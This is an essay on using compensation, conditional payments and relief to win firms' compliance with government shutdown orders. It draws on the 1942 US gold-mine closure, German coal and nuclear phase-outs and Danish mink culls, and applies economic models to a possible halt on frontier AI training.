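# Compensation and relief as tools for winning compliance with shutdown orders

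## Shutdown orders and the ways governments pay for them

A shutdown order is a government order to stop a previously lawful activity without taking the owner's property. Governments have issued such orders to gold mines in wartime, to nuclear power stations after an accident abroad, and to fur farms and hotels during a pandemic. Some paid the firms they closed, in one case billions of euros, and others paid nothing. The amounts paid are fairly easy to find, but it is much harder to tell whether the payments led firms to stop sooner, kept them out of court, or made the halt last. Some researchers now propose that governments halt, at least temporarily, the development of more capable AI models. A government that did so would have to decide whether to pay the companies and what it could expect in return.

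### How an order differs from a seizure, a tax or a buyout

The American gold-mine order of 1942 is an unusually clear example of a shutdown order. The War Production Board, which directed American wartime industry, issued Limitation Order L-208 on 8 October. FindLaw reproduces the order alongside the Supreme Court's 1958 decision on it. Mines that the Board classed as nonessential had seven days to stop breaking new ore and sixty days to end everything except upkeep. Wilful violation was a crime punishable by a fine or prison. The Board did not take possession of any mines, and the owners kept their machinery. They could mine again once the Board revoked the order on 30 June 1945.

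In a seizure, the government takes possession of property, and work often continues. In May 1943 the federal government took over most of the country's coal mines to avert a strike. It flew the American flag over them, put up placards reading "United States Property" and had the mine officials run them as its agents. One operator, Pewee Coal, sued. The Supreme Court held (opinion on Justia) that this was a taking, meaning an act that so deprives an owner of property that the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation. Pewee received $2,241.26. In 1958 the same court denied compensation to the gold-mine owners, who had lost nearly three years of production, because the government had never occupied or used their mines.

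A tax leaves the decision to shut down with the firm. In the Supreme Court's 2012 ruling on the Affordable Care Act, Chief Justice Roberts contrasted a command, which can carry criminal sanctions, with a tax, which leaves "a lawful choice to do or not do a certain act" to anyone willing to pay (passage in Open Casebook). A high enough tax might close a whole industry, but each owner would decide when to shut down.

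An owner can refuse a voluntary buyout, but Germany's coal phase-out used buyouts and orders under one law, and the two proved hard to separate. The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for energy networks, held seven auctions in which plant owners named the price at which they would stop burning coal. Owners of 41 plants, with a combined capacity of about 10.7 gigawatts, agreed to stop in return for payment. The last round sought 542 megawatts but drew bids for only about 280, at prices between €45,000 and €85,200 per megawatt, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023). The agency made up the shortfall by banning coal burning at a plant owned by the utility EnBW, without compensation. Since 2024 the agency has been able to use only uncompensated bans. An owner who declined to bid therefore risked having to close later without payment,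 so the auctions were not entirely voluntary.

### The forms of payment

The kinds of payment differ mostly in what triggers them. *Compensation* is money for a loss the order caused, whether a court requires it or the state agrees to pay. In 2021 Germany agreed to pay four utilities almost €2.5 billion for closing their nuclear reactors early, as World Nuclear News reported in *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*.

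*Relief* is discretionary help for those an order has hurt, such as grants, loans or wage support, and no legal claim determines its amount. When Germany closed hotels and many other businesses in November 2020, it offered them 75 per cent of their average weekly turnover in November 2019 for each week of closure, according to the German government's *Details for November assistance finalised*. Because the payment was based on turnover rather than loss, a business could come out ahead if its costs fell sharply while it was closed, but not if it had high rent and few savings.

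A *conditional payment* goes only to a firm that stops, or that stops by a set date. In November 2020, Denmark told its fur farmers to kill all their mink and offered a "tempo bonus" of 30 kroner for each animal killed before 19 November, according to DKNyt's news report *Minkavlere får forhøjet bonus for at slå mink hurtigt ihjel*. A farmer who killed 10,000 mink in time would receive a bonus of 300,000 kroner.

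*Relief in kind* is help other than cash. The gold-mine order let owners keep their mills and machine shops running on high-priority war orders, so a closed mine could still earn some income. In the same year, Congress passed the Murray-Patman Act to help dealers whose goods had been rationed. *General Cooling & Heating Corp. v. Reconstruction Finance Corp* (1945), from the United States District Court for the Southern District of Florida, explains that the Act allowed the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender, to buy the dealers' stock or lend against it. The appeal judges agreed, in a ruling published by Leagle, that the Act authorised such purchases but did not require them. Dealers could ask for this help but had no right to it. In practice, this is how relief of any kind differs from compensation that a court will enforce.

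Governments often combine these forms. The European Commission's *State Aid SA.61945 (2021/N)* (2021), the decision approving Denmark's main aid scheme for mink farmers, describes two offers alongside the bonus and the payment for the dead animals. Farmers who wanted to resume after the ban could have their fixed costs covered while it lasted. Those who wanted to leave the industry could hand their stables and machinery to the state, which would pay for them and for lost future earnings. Only farmers who took the first offer kept a working farm, and with it a reason to want the ban lifted.

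### Four outcomes that "compliance" blurs

Compliance, strictly, is doing what the order requires. In arguments about whether payment "works", the word tends to cover four different results:

- the activity stops;
- it stops quickly;
- the firm does not sue;
- the halt survives politically, so that no later government or legislature undoes it.

Strictly speaking, compliance covers only whether a firm stops the activity and how quickly. A firm can comply and still fight the order in court, in politics or in public. Acceptance means giving up that fight, and lawsuits and political survival relate to acceptance.

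Suppose a smelter earns its owner €1 million a month, and the government orders it to close within 90 days, with fines larger than any profit from staying open. If the government offers no payment, the owner runs the smelter until the ninetieth day, closes it, then sues for €50 million and gives money to candidates who promise repeal. If the government offers a €3 million bonus for closing within 30 days, the owner closes on day 30, because closing two months early costs only €2 million. The bonus makes the smelter close sooner, but the owner would have closed it anyway to avoid the fines, and the bonus gives the owner no reason to drop the €50 million claim or stop backing the candidates.

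Suppose instead that the government offers no bonus and, a year after the closure, pays €30 million on condition that the owner withdraws the suit. The payment ends the suit but does not make the smelter close any sooner. The owner might still want repeal if the furnaces could run again.

Germany's nuclear settlement resembles this second version. Eight reactors closed at once in 2011, and the utilities then spent years suing. They agreed to drop their cases in return for the 2021 payment, and the government said that the agreement had "no consequences for the nuclear phaseout". The payment came too late to affect the 2011 closures, and its visible effect was to end the litigation.

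Offering compensation does not reliably keep firms out of court, because they can still dispute the amount. pv magazine's *Germany launches first auction of coal exit compensation payments* (2020) reports that the power company Steag was preparing a constitutional complaint against the law as the first auction opened. Steag wanted the auctions to cover more capacity and the compensation figures to be treated as provisional.

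### Why paid and unpaid halts are hard to compare

Governments tend to pay where they expect resistance to a shutdown order, so comparing past shutdowns with and without payment doesn't reliably show whether payment helps.

Nacke, Vinichenko and colleagues, in *Compensating affected parties necessary for rapid coal phase-out but expensive if extended* (2024), counted 43 countries with dated pledges to phase out coal power and 24 with policies to compensate those affected. Every pledging country with both a large coal fleet (20 gigawatts or more) and a relatively ambitious pledge had such a policy. Among countries with small fleets and little or no mining, 18 planned less than $2 billion each and 20 planned nothing. Nacke and colleagues conclude that compensation is essential to a large and rapid phase-out. That may be right, but the figures would look the same if governments facing strong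 coal industries felt obliged to pay whether or not the money changed anyone's behaviour. No country with a large fleet and a relatively ambitious pledge withheld compensation, so there is no comparison case. The researchers also urge caution about their statistical estimates because there are so few cases.

If governments pay where resistance is strongest, a simple comparison of paid and unpaid shutdowns will make payment look less effective than it is, because the paid ones will be more disputed. Sometimes the dispute even leads to the payment. RWE (2021), one of the four nuclear utilities, noted in welcoming the settlement that the constitutional court had ordered the legislature to resolve compensation in December 2016 and again in September 2020. A tally of shutdowns would record this as a paid closure with many lawsuits, but the lawsuits don't show that payment failed to prevent them,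 because they helped bring it about.

Payment can also look more effective than it is, because some of the firms that stop were going to stop anyway. An owner who already plans to close a plant has good reason to sell the closure to the state. Unpaid orders can look effective for the same reason. After an earlier coal auction fell short, the Bundesnetzagentur ordered the carmaker Volkswagen to stop burning coal at one of its power stations. The energy news site RenewEconomy reported that Volkswagen intended to shut the station even earlier, so its full compliance is weak evidence that the order had any effect.

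By September 2026, enough German coal plants had closed to put the country well past its 2029 target, and for the third time the Bundesnetzagentur did not need to ban any. Its *Coal phaseout* (2026) attributes this to plants leaving the market voluntarily and to lignite closures that were already planned. But Germany had agreed a closure schedule with compensation for individual lignite plants, so payment may also have contributed to some of these seemingly natural exits. Anyone who credits the auctions or the bans needs an estimate of how many plants would have closed without them.

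Comparing firms under a single law is of limited help because the paid and unpaid firms differ in other ways. In the final coal auction, every participating plant had a capacity below 150 megawatts, while the plant that closed without payment had nearly 780. The law also directs bans at the oldest plants first. The effect of Denmark's bonus is hard to isolate for a similar reason. Farmers in seven municipalities in North Jutland could earn an extra 10 kroner per mink for finishing by 12 November, but the authorities were most worried about the virus in these areas.

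The shutdowns also differed in length and circumstances. The gold-mine order lasted under three years, carried criminal penalties and came during a war, when open defiance would have looked unpatriotic. The nuclear closures were permanent and followed the Fukushima accident. German hotel owners expected to reopen within weeks or months. Whether or not they are compensated, owners who will reopen soon have less to sue over than those who never will, and none of these cases isolates the effect of compensation.

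### What a halt to AI training would stop

A developer trains an AI model by running large amounts of text and other data through specialised chips and adjusting billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs improve. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. It needs similar chips, and it is what customers pay for. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. California's 2025 law defines the term as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

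A training halt is a government order to stop developing more capable frontier models while allowing existing ones to run. It is gentler than the gold-mine order in one respect, because the companies would keep their current income. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a version in which companies must use all their computing power to serve outside customers.

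It would also be harder to check. Anyone can see whether a mine is working, but training and inference happen on the same kind of machine, and some training methods consist largely of running a model and keeping its best answers as new training data. Even the simplest of the four outcomes, that the activity stops, would be open to dispute. AI Futures Project therefore suggests that companies agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data, and that auditors with extensive access inside the companies check how they use their computers.

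Several groups could lose money under a shutdown order. Developers would lose the expected return on unfinished models, along with some frustrated investment, meaning money spent in reliance on earlier law that the order makes worthless. Their existing models might earn for longer if every competitor also had to stop, since no newer model would replace them, but a halt in one country would leave its companies exposed to rivals abroad. Cloud companies and data-centre owners have built capacity partly for training, and they would lose the income from whatever part of it inference customers did not take up. Their lenders are also exposed, because they rely on that capacity earning enough to repay its construction. Chip makers would lose future orders. Staff could lose jobs or, if they hold shares in their employer, savings.

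The order would not target most of these people, and past schemes have differed in how much help they gave to those outside the target. Denmark set aside about 4 billion kroner for some 150 businesses that depended on mink farming, including feed suppliers and the fur auction house. Germany's November aid covered firms that regularly earned 80 per cent of their turnover from businesses the order had closed. A company that rents data centres to a single AI developer might qualify under a similar rule. A chip maker with customers in many industries probably would not, and would have its own reasons to lobby against the halt.

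## What theory predicts about paying firms to stop

Unlike its suppliers, a company under a shutdown order has to decide whether to obey. A simple model of that decision shows which payments could change it.

### The firm's choice

Suppose a firm can earn a profit of L by ignoring a shutdown order. With probability p the government catches and punishes it, and the fine is F, so defiance is worth L − pF on average. If the government offers a conditional payment of S, stopping is worth S. The firm stops when S is at least as large as L − pF, or, rearranged:

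S + pF ≥ L

Suppose a firm would earn $100 million by carrying on and faces a 30 per cent chance of a $200 million fine. The expected penalty is $60 million, so the government has to offer $40 million. If the chance of a fine falls to 15 per cent, the expected penalty falls to $30 million and the payment has to rise to $70 million. If the chance rises to 50 per cent, the expected penalty equals the profit and the firm will stop without payment.

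L includes only the profit the firm could collect by defying the order, which may be far less than the shutdown would cost it. If the police can lock the gates within a week, the firm gains at most a week's profit by holding out, so it could obey without compensation even if the shutdown cost it billions.

In this model, a dollar of reward gives the firm the same incentive to stop as a dollar of expected penalty. *Carrots vs. Sticks* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2017) shows that this holds under a broad set of conditions, but the two tools have different limits. A fine can't take more than the firm has. If the firm in the example has assets of $200 million, a fine of $1 billion deters it no more than the existing one, so the government must either raise the chance of punishment or pay the firm to stop. Prison sentences for managers avoid this limit. The government's budget limits rewards.

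A successful threat also costs the government less than a successful reward. The government must pay a reward each time a firm complies, but it can reuse a threat that it didn't have to carry out. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2010) call this the "multiplication effect" in *Carrots, sticks, and the multiplication effect*. Their extreme case is a dictator who enslaves the whole world with one bullet by threatening each person in turn. This depends on the victims being unable to act together. An industry of four or five companies, whose lawyers can easily talk to one another, might defy an order jointly, and the government would then need to be able to punish all of them.

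Inspectors' mistakes weaken rewards and fines equally. If inspectors check every firm but misjudge one in ten of those that stopped and one in ten of those that did not, a $100 million reward or fine gives a firm the same incentive to stop as $80 million would with perfect inspections. Persuading a firm that would lose $100 million by stopping would take a reward or fine of $125 million. If inspectors do no better than a coin toss, no reward or fine has any effect, because a firm's treatment no longer depends on whether it stopped. This matters for a halt to AI training because inspectors could mistake training for inference.

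A government rarely knows how much each firm would lose by stopping. Suppose three firms each face an expected penalty of $60 million and would lose $70 million, $85 million and $100 million by stopping. They need payments of $10 million, $25 million and $40 million, or $75 million in all. A government that can't tell them apart has to offer each firm $40 million to get all three to stop, and spends $120 million.

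### Money a firm receives either way

Now suppose the government gives the firm a grant, U, whether or not it stops. Stopping is then worth U + S and defying is worth U + L − pF, so U cancels out when the firm compares them. A firm that would defy the order without a grant would still defy it after receiving $500 million.

The prospect of court-ordered compensation gives a firm some reason to stop, because a firm that kept operating has no loss to claim for. It works like a payment conditional on stopping, reduced by the chance of losing the case and the years of waiting. A 30 per cent chance of winning $80 million is worth at most $24 million to the firm when it decides whether to stop.

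Unconditional money could still matter in other ways, most clearly by keeping a company solvent. Suppose a company owes $50 million this year, cannot borrow, and has a business that will be worth $200 million once the halt ends. If it stops, it cannot pay its creditors, and its owners lose everything. If it defies the order, it has a 60 per cent chance of a fine that leaves the owners with nothing and a 40 per cent chance of earning $100 million, paying its debt and keeping the business. Defiance is therefore worth $100 million on average, so the owners do better by defying the order. A $50 million grant, paid either way, would let the company stop and still pay its debt. The owners would then have a $200 million business to lose, and defiance would be worth only $120 million on average, so the company would stop. The grant would not change the decision of a company that had plenty of cash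 or could borrow.

Perceived fairness is harder to quantify. An owner who feels cheated may resist even when resistance costs money, and in the model this resentment acts like extra profit from defiance. If the resentment is equivalent to $15 million in profit, a gesture that removes it is as effective as a $15 million conditional payment. Resentment probably matters more in a family business than in a company whose managers answer to thousands of shareholders.

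Payment might also reduce lobbying. *The Hidden Function of Takings Compensation*, an essay on American property law, lists among the usual reasons for compensation the need to keep powerful owners from blocking useful projects. Suppose a proposed order would cost a firm $100 million, and a $10 million campaign would cut the chance of its passing by 20 percentage points. The campaign is worth $20 million to the firm, so the firm runs it. If the proposal includes $80 million in compensation, defeating it would save the firm only $20 million. The campaign is then worth only $4 million, so the firm doesn't run it. But once the order has passed and the firm has been paid, repeal would again be worth nearly $100 million if most of the halt still lay ahead. Payment would therefore deter the firm from lobbying for repeal only if it had to return the money on restarting.

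In *Transition Policy* (2003), the legal economist Kaplow gives the example of taxi owners who paid a lot for their licences and fight deregulation unless someone compensates them. Kaplow worries that buying off such opponents may mean paying influential losers and not others, whether or not the reform is a good one. Kaplow also worries that an industry that expects compensation whenever it loses a privilege has more reason to lobby for privileges in the first place.

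### Timing and holding out

The same reasoning applies to when a firm stops. Suppose waiting another month earns the firm $10 million in profit and adds $4 million to its expected penalty, a net gain of $6 million. If the government's offer falls by $7 million a month, the firm does better to stop now. If it falls by $5 million, the firm does better to wait. A flat offer of any size, open for a year, gives the firm no reason to stop until the year is nearly over. Denmark attached a deadline to its bonus for mink farmers because a drop in the offer is what hurries a firm.

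An offer that the firm expects to grow has the opposite effect. If the firm thinks the government will add $3 million next month, waiting is worth $9 million. Firms learn to expect increases when governments improve an offer that few accepted. Kaplow writes that if a government announces one policy on compensation and repeatedly follows another, its promises "will eventually be ignored". Officials therefore have to stick to a final offer and be willing to impose something worse on firms that refuse it.

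Firms can start holding out for payment before the government orders them to close. A plant that loses $2 million a month would normally close. But if its owner expects the government to pay $30 million for closures ten months from now, keeping it open until then costs $20 million and brings in $30 million. The prospect of payment therefore delays a closure that would have happened without it. A government can reduce this problem by acting soon after it first mentions payment, or by making firms that close early eligible too.

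### When rivals also have to stop

A firm that stops alone may lose its customers to a competitor. In this example, two firms sell similar products, and both are under orders to stop developing new ones. The table shows what one of them earns, in millions of dollars, before any payment or penalty.

| | Rival carries on | Rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| Firm carries on | 100 | 140 |
| Firm stops | 0 | 70 |

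If the rival carries on, stopping costs the firm 100. With the same expected penalty of 60, it needs a payment of 40 to stop. If the rival stops, the firm earns 70 from its existing products if it also stops, and 140 if it carries on. Stopping then costs it 70, so it needs only 10. The government could get both firms to stop for 20 in total if each believes the other will stop, compared with 80 if each believes the other will carry on.

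If each firm is offered a payment between those levels, such as 20, it stops if it expects the other to stop and carries on if it expects the other to carry on. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a theoretical paper on coordination failures in labour markets and AI governance, analyses firms that likewise restrain themselves if their rival does and expand if it expands. The government could instead promise each firm 10 if its rival stops and 40 if it doesn't. Each firm then does at least as well by stopping, whatever it expects of the other, and when both stop the government pays 20 in total. But the firms have to believe that the government would pay the 40 if a rival carried on.

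A joint halt isn't always cheaper, though. If a firm racing alone would earn 190, because it could take the whole market for good, then stopping alongside its rival means giving up 120. The firm would need a payment of 60, more than it would need to stop alone. When firms stand to gain more by cheating, a joint halt costs more unless inspection is better or penalties are heavier.

Distrust makes stopping first riskier. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that fear their rival might irrationally never stop. A firm that stops first doesn't know whether its rival is like this, or how quickly the rival will learn that it has stopped. Under the paper's main assumptions, stopping together on a known date takes less trust. A shutdown order can set that date if it covers all the competing firms. Firms with foreign competitors outside the order stay in the left-hand column of the table.

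Rival firms might sometimes pause without being paid. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-maximising AI firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a full pause to a full race, without government intervention. In the model, firms that are level with each other both pause if their technology is only a little above a safety threshold, but race if it is well above it. If that is right, a government that orders a halt late would need more money or more force than one that orders it early. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) models an AI race in which rewards and punishments between competitors can also make safe development more common, though too much punishment risks over-regulation. Both models are idealised, and neither includes a government paying firms.

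### Whether governments should promise compensation

American lawyers and economists have argued much less about payment as a way to get firms to stop than about whether the government should compensate owners at all, mostly with land in mind. Their dispute matters for shutdown orders because firms decide how much to invest partly by guessing what they would receive if ordered to stop.

In a 1967 article in the Harvard Law Review, the law professor Frank Michelman proposed weighing two costs. *Settlement costs* are the time, effort and resources needed to work out what each claimant should get, including claimants with similar cases. *Demoralization costs* are the harm done by not paying. They include the distress of the losers and their sympathisers, and the production lost when they, or onlookers who fear the same treatment, work and invest less. Under Michelman's rule, the government should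 compensate when demoralization costs exceed settlement costs, and should abandon the measure if each of the two costs exceeds the measure's net benefit.

Suppose a halt has a net benefit of $50 million, and leaving the firms unpaid would cause $20 million in demoralization costs. The government should pay if settling their claims costs $8 million, but not if thousands of suppliers could bring similar claims and settling them all would cost $30 million. The rule tends to favour paying a few companies with audited accounts over paying everyone who does business with them. *The Political Economy of Just Compensation* (Fischel, 1996) used the same pair of costs to examine the military draft, which it treated as a taking of conscripts' labour.

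Michelman also rejected the popular rule that the government owes nothing to a business that does harm. He imagined a brickworks built on isolated land that a growing city later surrounds. The smoke bothers the neighbours, but their arrival caused the conflict as much as the brickworks did. If the only justification for closing the works is that the neighbours gain more than the brickmaker loses, Michelman saw no reason to treat the brickmaker's claim to compensation as weaker than that of someone whose land the city wants for a park.

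In *The Taking of Land*, Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984) found that if an owner's earlier investment doesn't affect whether the government takes the land, paying no compensation is efficient and paying full compensation is not. Full compensation creates moral hazard, the tendency to invest more or take more risk when someone else will cover the loss.

Suppose a firm can spend $10 million on equipment that will earn $12 million, unless a halt comes first and makes the equipment worthless. The chance of a halt is 30 per cent.

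| | Return if no halt | Return if halted | Average return | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compensation | 12 | 0 | 8.4 | −1.6 |
| Full compensation | 12 | 12 | 12 | 2 |

Without compensation the firm expects to lose $1.6 million and doesn't invest, but with full compensation it is sure of a $2 million profit and goes ahead. Society then spends $10 million on equipment that will produce $8.4 million on average, and taxpayers cover the difference along with the firm's profit. This wasteful investment can also make a later halt harder to enforce, since a firm with more equipment has more profit to lose by stopping.

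The effect of promised compensation on investment depends on the chance of a halt. Below one in six, the investment pays even without compensation, so the promise changes nothing. At 30 per cent, the firm still wouldn't invest if promised less than about $5.3 million. *Government Relief for Risk Associated with Government Action* (Kaplow 1989) shows in a formal model that relief which grows with the loss distorts investment, and notes that a fixed sum would not. A government could come close to a fixed sum by basing payments on a firm's capacity in some year before anyone expected a halt.

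Some later writers think the problem is small or absent. *Uncompensated Takings*, an article in the Texas Law Review, works through a similar example and argues that the real inefficiency is likely to be negligible. Miceli (2007), in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, built a model in which the compensation rule does not affect how much landowners invest. Both works are about land, though, and the owner of an ordinary plot seldom has reason to expect the government to take it. Companies in an industry whose closure is already under public debate could easily put the chance of a shutdown above one in six.

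Blume and colleagues concluded that when investment does affect the government's decision, neither zero nor full compensation is generally efficient. An uncompensated firm might even build more than it needs, to make a halt too costly for the government to order. Kaplow doubts that this happens much, because one owner's building rarely changes a project and regulations usually apply to whole classes of activity. His objection is less convincing for an industry with a handful of very large companies, where one firm's spending could noticeably change the cost of a halt.

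In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, Kaplow (1986) had already extended the case against compensation from land to legal change in general. He argued that uncertainty about government policy is much like other business uncertainty. Always compensating for losses from new laws encourages investment in whatever the law is likely to forbid, just as always compensating people for floods encourages them to build on flood plains. Investors can protect themselves by buying insurance or spreading their money across many companies. On this view, when regulators ban a product that turns out to be dangerous, the maker's loss is useful because the fear of such losses makes other firms more careful about what they build.

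That argument assumes that governments mostly halt the right things. Kaplow stressed this in 2003 and blamed some misreadings of his earlier article on his own "excessive exuberance or carelessness". If officials ban useful products about as often as dangerous ones, fear of a ban without compensation deters good investments too.

The best-known reply to the case against compensation is that a government that doesn't have to pay will order too many halts, because officials treat a cost as zero when it never appears in their budget. Economists call this *fiscal illusion*. Suppose a halt would bring the public $50 million in benefits and cost firms $80 million. A government that ignores the firms' losses would order the halt, but it wouldn't if it had to pay them the $80 million. Blume and colleagues acknowledged that compensation may be necessary to correct such a government's incentives.

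Kaplow answers that the benefits don't usually appear in the budget either. A finance ministry that saw only the $80 million bill might refuse the same halt even if it prevented $200 million worth of illness. Firms with large losses are also good at bringing those losses to officials' attention, and paying them could produce more halts by reducing their opposition. Kaplow found little evidence on which effect is stronger. He cites a 1979 study in which Cordes and Weisbrod found that federal highway money tended to shift towards states with lower compensation requirements. This suggests that having to pay discourages projects, at least for roads.

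This dispute matters for when to promise compensation, though neither side was mainly concerned with whether firms obey. Compensation announced after an order cannot change investments that firms have already made, but it can still get them to stop sooner or lobby less. The harm comes later, when investors in the next risky industry take the payment as a precedent.

### Predictions to test

These models make several predictions that past shutdowns could bear out or contradict.

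- Firms stop unpaid when the expected penalty exceeds the profit they could earn by defiance. Money they would receive either way changes this mainly for firms that are short of cash.
- Conditional payments make the most difference where enforcement is weak. Firms bunch their closures just before a payment falls, and delay when they expect a better offer.
- A firm accepts less money when it can see that its rivals are stopping on the same date, unless the reward for breaking ranks is very large. It asks for more when foreign rivals are exempt.
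- Firms lobby less against a halt if they would lose their compensation by defeating it. Once they have money they can keep, they have as much reason to seek repeal as unpaid firms.
- As a halt becomes more likely, firms that expect nothing cut their investment, while firms that expect full compensation keep building.

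## Unpaid wartime closures and the American law on compensation

The closure of American gold mines in 1942 fits the first of those predictions. The government offered the owners nothing for closing and made disobedience a crime, and the mines stopped. The owners then spent years asking Congress and the courts for compensation, and lost in the Supreme Court in 1958. That decision and later ones on land, crops and trade secrets determine what an American company could expect to receive after a shutdown order today.

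### How the gold mines closed

The War Production Board shut gold mines to free miners for copper mines. McKinney (2018) explains in *Order L-208*, a history of the closure, that copper mines were losing men to better-paying shipyards and aircraft factories, and that practically all munitions contained copper. By March 1942 federal officials had already cut more than 200 gold mines off from new machinery and supplies. Order L-208, issued on 8 October, also stopped them from mining with the equipment and supplies they already had. It exempted small mines, such as underground ones that had produced no more than 1,200 tons of ore in 1941. The Board also spared mines whose ore contained enough copper, zinc or other useful metal.

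The order was easy to enforce. Besides fines and prison, a violator risked losing access to every material the Board controlled. Owners had to keep records of stock and output, which inspectors could examine. An owner who defied the order might also have struggled to sell the mine's gold. The Idaho Maryland mine in California, the second largest in the country, sold only to the United States Mint, according to McKinney.

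The findings of fact printed with Chief Judge Jones's dissent in *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States*, a later compensation case, describe what individual mines did. Homestake, in South Dakota, the country's largest gold producer, stopped breaking new ore on 15 October, the day the ban on doing so took effect. Idaho Maryland ended production on the same day, "under threat of criminal prosecution". Neither stopped before the deadline, as one would expect of firms that had no bonus for stopping early.

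Both mines obeyed the order but asked the Board for exceptions. The Board let Homestake use up to 60 workers for six months to bring up ore it had already broken, and the mine closed fully in June 1943. Idaho Maryland reported that its tunnels were collapsing. In May 1944 the Board let it resume limited mining with no more than 200 men, all over 40 and not working in other industries. The Board refused its request for more men that November. These exceptions gave owners a lawful way to reduce their losses, which probably made defiance less tempting.

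National output, as recorded in *Gold and Silver*, a table of historical statistics, gives a rough picture of compliance.

| Year | US gold output (thousand troy ounces) |
|---|---|
| 1941 | 4,751 |
| 1942 | 3,457 |
| 1943 | 1,364 |
| 1944 | 998 |
| 1945 | 955 |
| 1947 | 2,109 |
| 1956 | 1,832 |

Output fell by almost four-fifths between 1941 and 1944, but the order did not cause the whole fall. Idaho Maryland's workforce had shrunk from more than 800 in December 1941 to 212 by the day of the order. Homestake is better evidence of the order's effect, since it closed because the government told it to. It had enough workers to run at full capacity and enough of most supplies to last the whole closure, and the court found that it could have kept mining at a profit.

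The effect of the penalties is harder to separate from that of patriotism. Errol MacBoyle, who owned the Idaho Maryland mine, spent months in Washington arguing against the restrictions that preceded the order. McKinney reports that a military officer asked him, "Don't you want to win the war?" MacBoyle began opening conversations by promising that gold miners would let their mines flood if they thought mining was hindering victory. A company facing a peacetime order would feel much less patriotic pressure.

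The owners complied with the order but did not accept it. Two days after the Board issued it, 21 senators from 12 western states asked President Roosevelt to suspend it, pointing out that Canada and South Africa were still mining gold. In 1943 members of Congress introduced bills to rescind the order, and the Senate passed one to protect mine owners from their creditors. The House passed none of them. The unpaid halt therefore lasted almost 33 months despite organised political opposition, although the war must have helped to sustain it.

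The gold mines closed as the Board ordered, but the closure did very little for the copper mines it was meant to help. Board officials later agreed that no more than about 100 gold miners had gone to other mines and stayed for a year. Of the 51 Homestake workers who took jobs at a molybdenum mine in Colorado, only six stayed a year. Many gold miners were middle-aged and owned their homes, and the government had no power to make them move.

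The closures also hurt many people besides the owners. In and around the city of Lead, beside Homestake, more than 750 homes and 36 business premises stood empty. South Dakota lost about a tenth of its state revenue. Central Eureka, a smaller Californian mine, complained in 1943 that pumping out water and replacing timbers was draining its funds, and that it might never reopen if it let the mine flood. It reopened in 1947 or 1948, but American gold output in 1956 was still far below its 1941 level. Flooded and collapsed workings may partly explain this. Rising costs probably mattered too, since the official gold price had not changed since 1934.

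### Sixteen years without payment

Nobody paid the owners during the war, and Congress was unwilling to pay them afterwards. Representative Engle of California introduced the first compensation bill in 1945, and it died in committee. A similar Senate bill of 1949 never came to a vote because individual senators kept objecting.

The first lawsuit also failed. In 1950 the Court of Claims, which heard claims for money against the federal government, dismissed a case brought by a small mine called Oro Fino. Three larger companies sued about a month before the six-year time limit ran out, alleging in much more detail that the order had been arbitrary. In 1952 the court let their cases proceed. By then the time limit had passed for many other owners, some of whom had probably seen no point in suing after Oro Fino lost. Within two weeks of the ruling, Senator McCarran of Nevada introduced a bill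 to let them sue. It became law on 14 July 1952 and gave every affected owner one more year to file a claim.

Six companies won in the U.S. Court of Claims in *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States* (1956). The court reached its decision partly by comparing L-208 with two other wartime orders. In 1941 the government had told owners of raw silk that they could sell only to the government or to buyers it chose. The court had treated this as a taking from the day of the order, months before any silk changed hands, because the owners were already holding the silk for the government's use. In 1942 the Board had directed a paper company to send its pulpwood to other users, and the company's mill closed for lack of wood. The court had refused compensation for the mill because its closure was only a side effect of moving a scarce material.

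The government argued that L-208 was like the pulpwood order, since it kept scarce equipment out of an unimportant industry. The court disagreed. Earlier orders had already stopped the mines from buying almost anything, and L-208 did not send their existing equipment to anyone. It prevented the owners from mining, the only profitable use of a gold mine. The court held that the government had taken their right to mine for as long as the order lasted. Three other companies lost because they couldn't show that they could have kept operating without the order.

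The government also argued that if the order was arbitrary, officials had acted without authority and the government owed nothing. In its view, the owners should have disobeyed the order or asked a court to block it. Judge Laramore accepted much of this argument in dissent. Jones also dissented, but thought that seeking an injunction in wartime was "not a very practical remedy", because it would make a company look as though it were obstructing the war effort. A rule like Laramore's discourages cooperation, because a company that knew it would lose its claim by complying quietly would have good reason to go to court on the first day.

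The Supreme Court reversed the decision in June 1958 in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co*. Justice Burton reasoned that the government had not occupied the mines and needed neither them nor their gold. He found its aim of freeing equipment and workers for more urgent uses reasonable, even if few miners moved. He also wrote that owners are not necessarily entitled to compensation for losing the most profitable use of their property, and that temporary economic restrictions in wartime were "insignificant" beside the lives and freedom that people lose in war without compensation. He read the 1952 Act as only lifting the time limit. The government had estimated that losing would cost it between $30 million and $60 million.

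Two Supreme Court justices dissented. Justice Frankfurter wanted the Court of Claims to decide first whether Congress had meant the 1952 Act to create a right to payment. Justice Harlan wrote that L-208 was the only order of the war whose terms required a lawful, productive industry to shut down at severe cost. The government wanted only for the mines to stand idle and release their miners, and they did. Harlan saw no reason for compensation to depend on whether officials had gone through the formality of planting a flag, as they had at the coal mines.

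Harlan was right that the owner's loss can be the same whether the government closes a business or seizes it. Under the majority's approach, compensation depends heavily on which method the government uses, so a government that wants to save money will order a closure. The majority's best answer is the practical point that wartime rules on prices, rents and materials cost almost everyone something, and the government could not have paid for all of it. That answer is less convincing for an order that singles out one industry.

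It took almost sixteen years to settle whether the owners would receive anything, and the prospect of compensation can hardly have influenced their decision to close. In October 1942 they faced an immediate criminal penalty for refusing and had, at best, a distant and uncertain claim to compensation.

### Car makers, dealers and Britain's closed factories

Car makers also had to stop making their main product in 1942, but the government gave them war work. According to the findings in the gold case, the industry largely converted to war production, though some of its plant may have stood idle. The government paid the makers for the weapons and vehicles they supplied, but not for the cars they could no longer build. They received this relief in kind because the government had banned car production to free their factories for the war.

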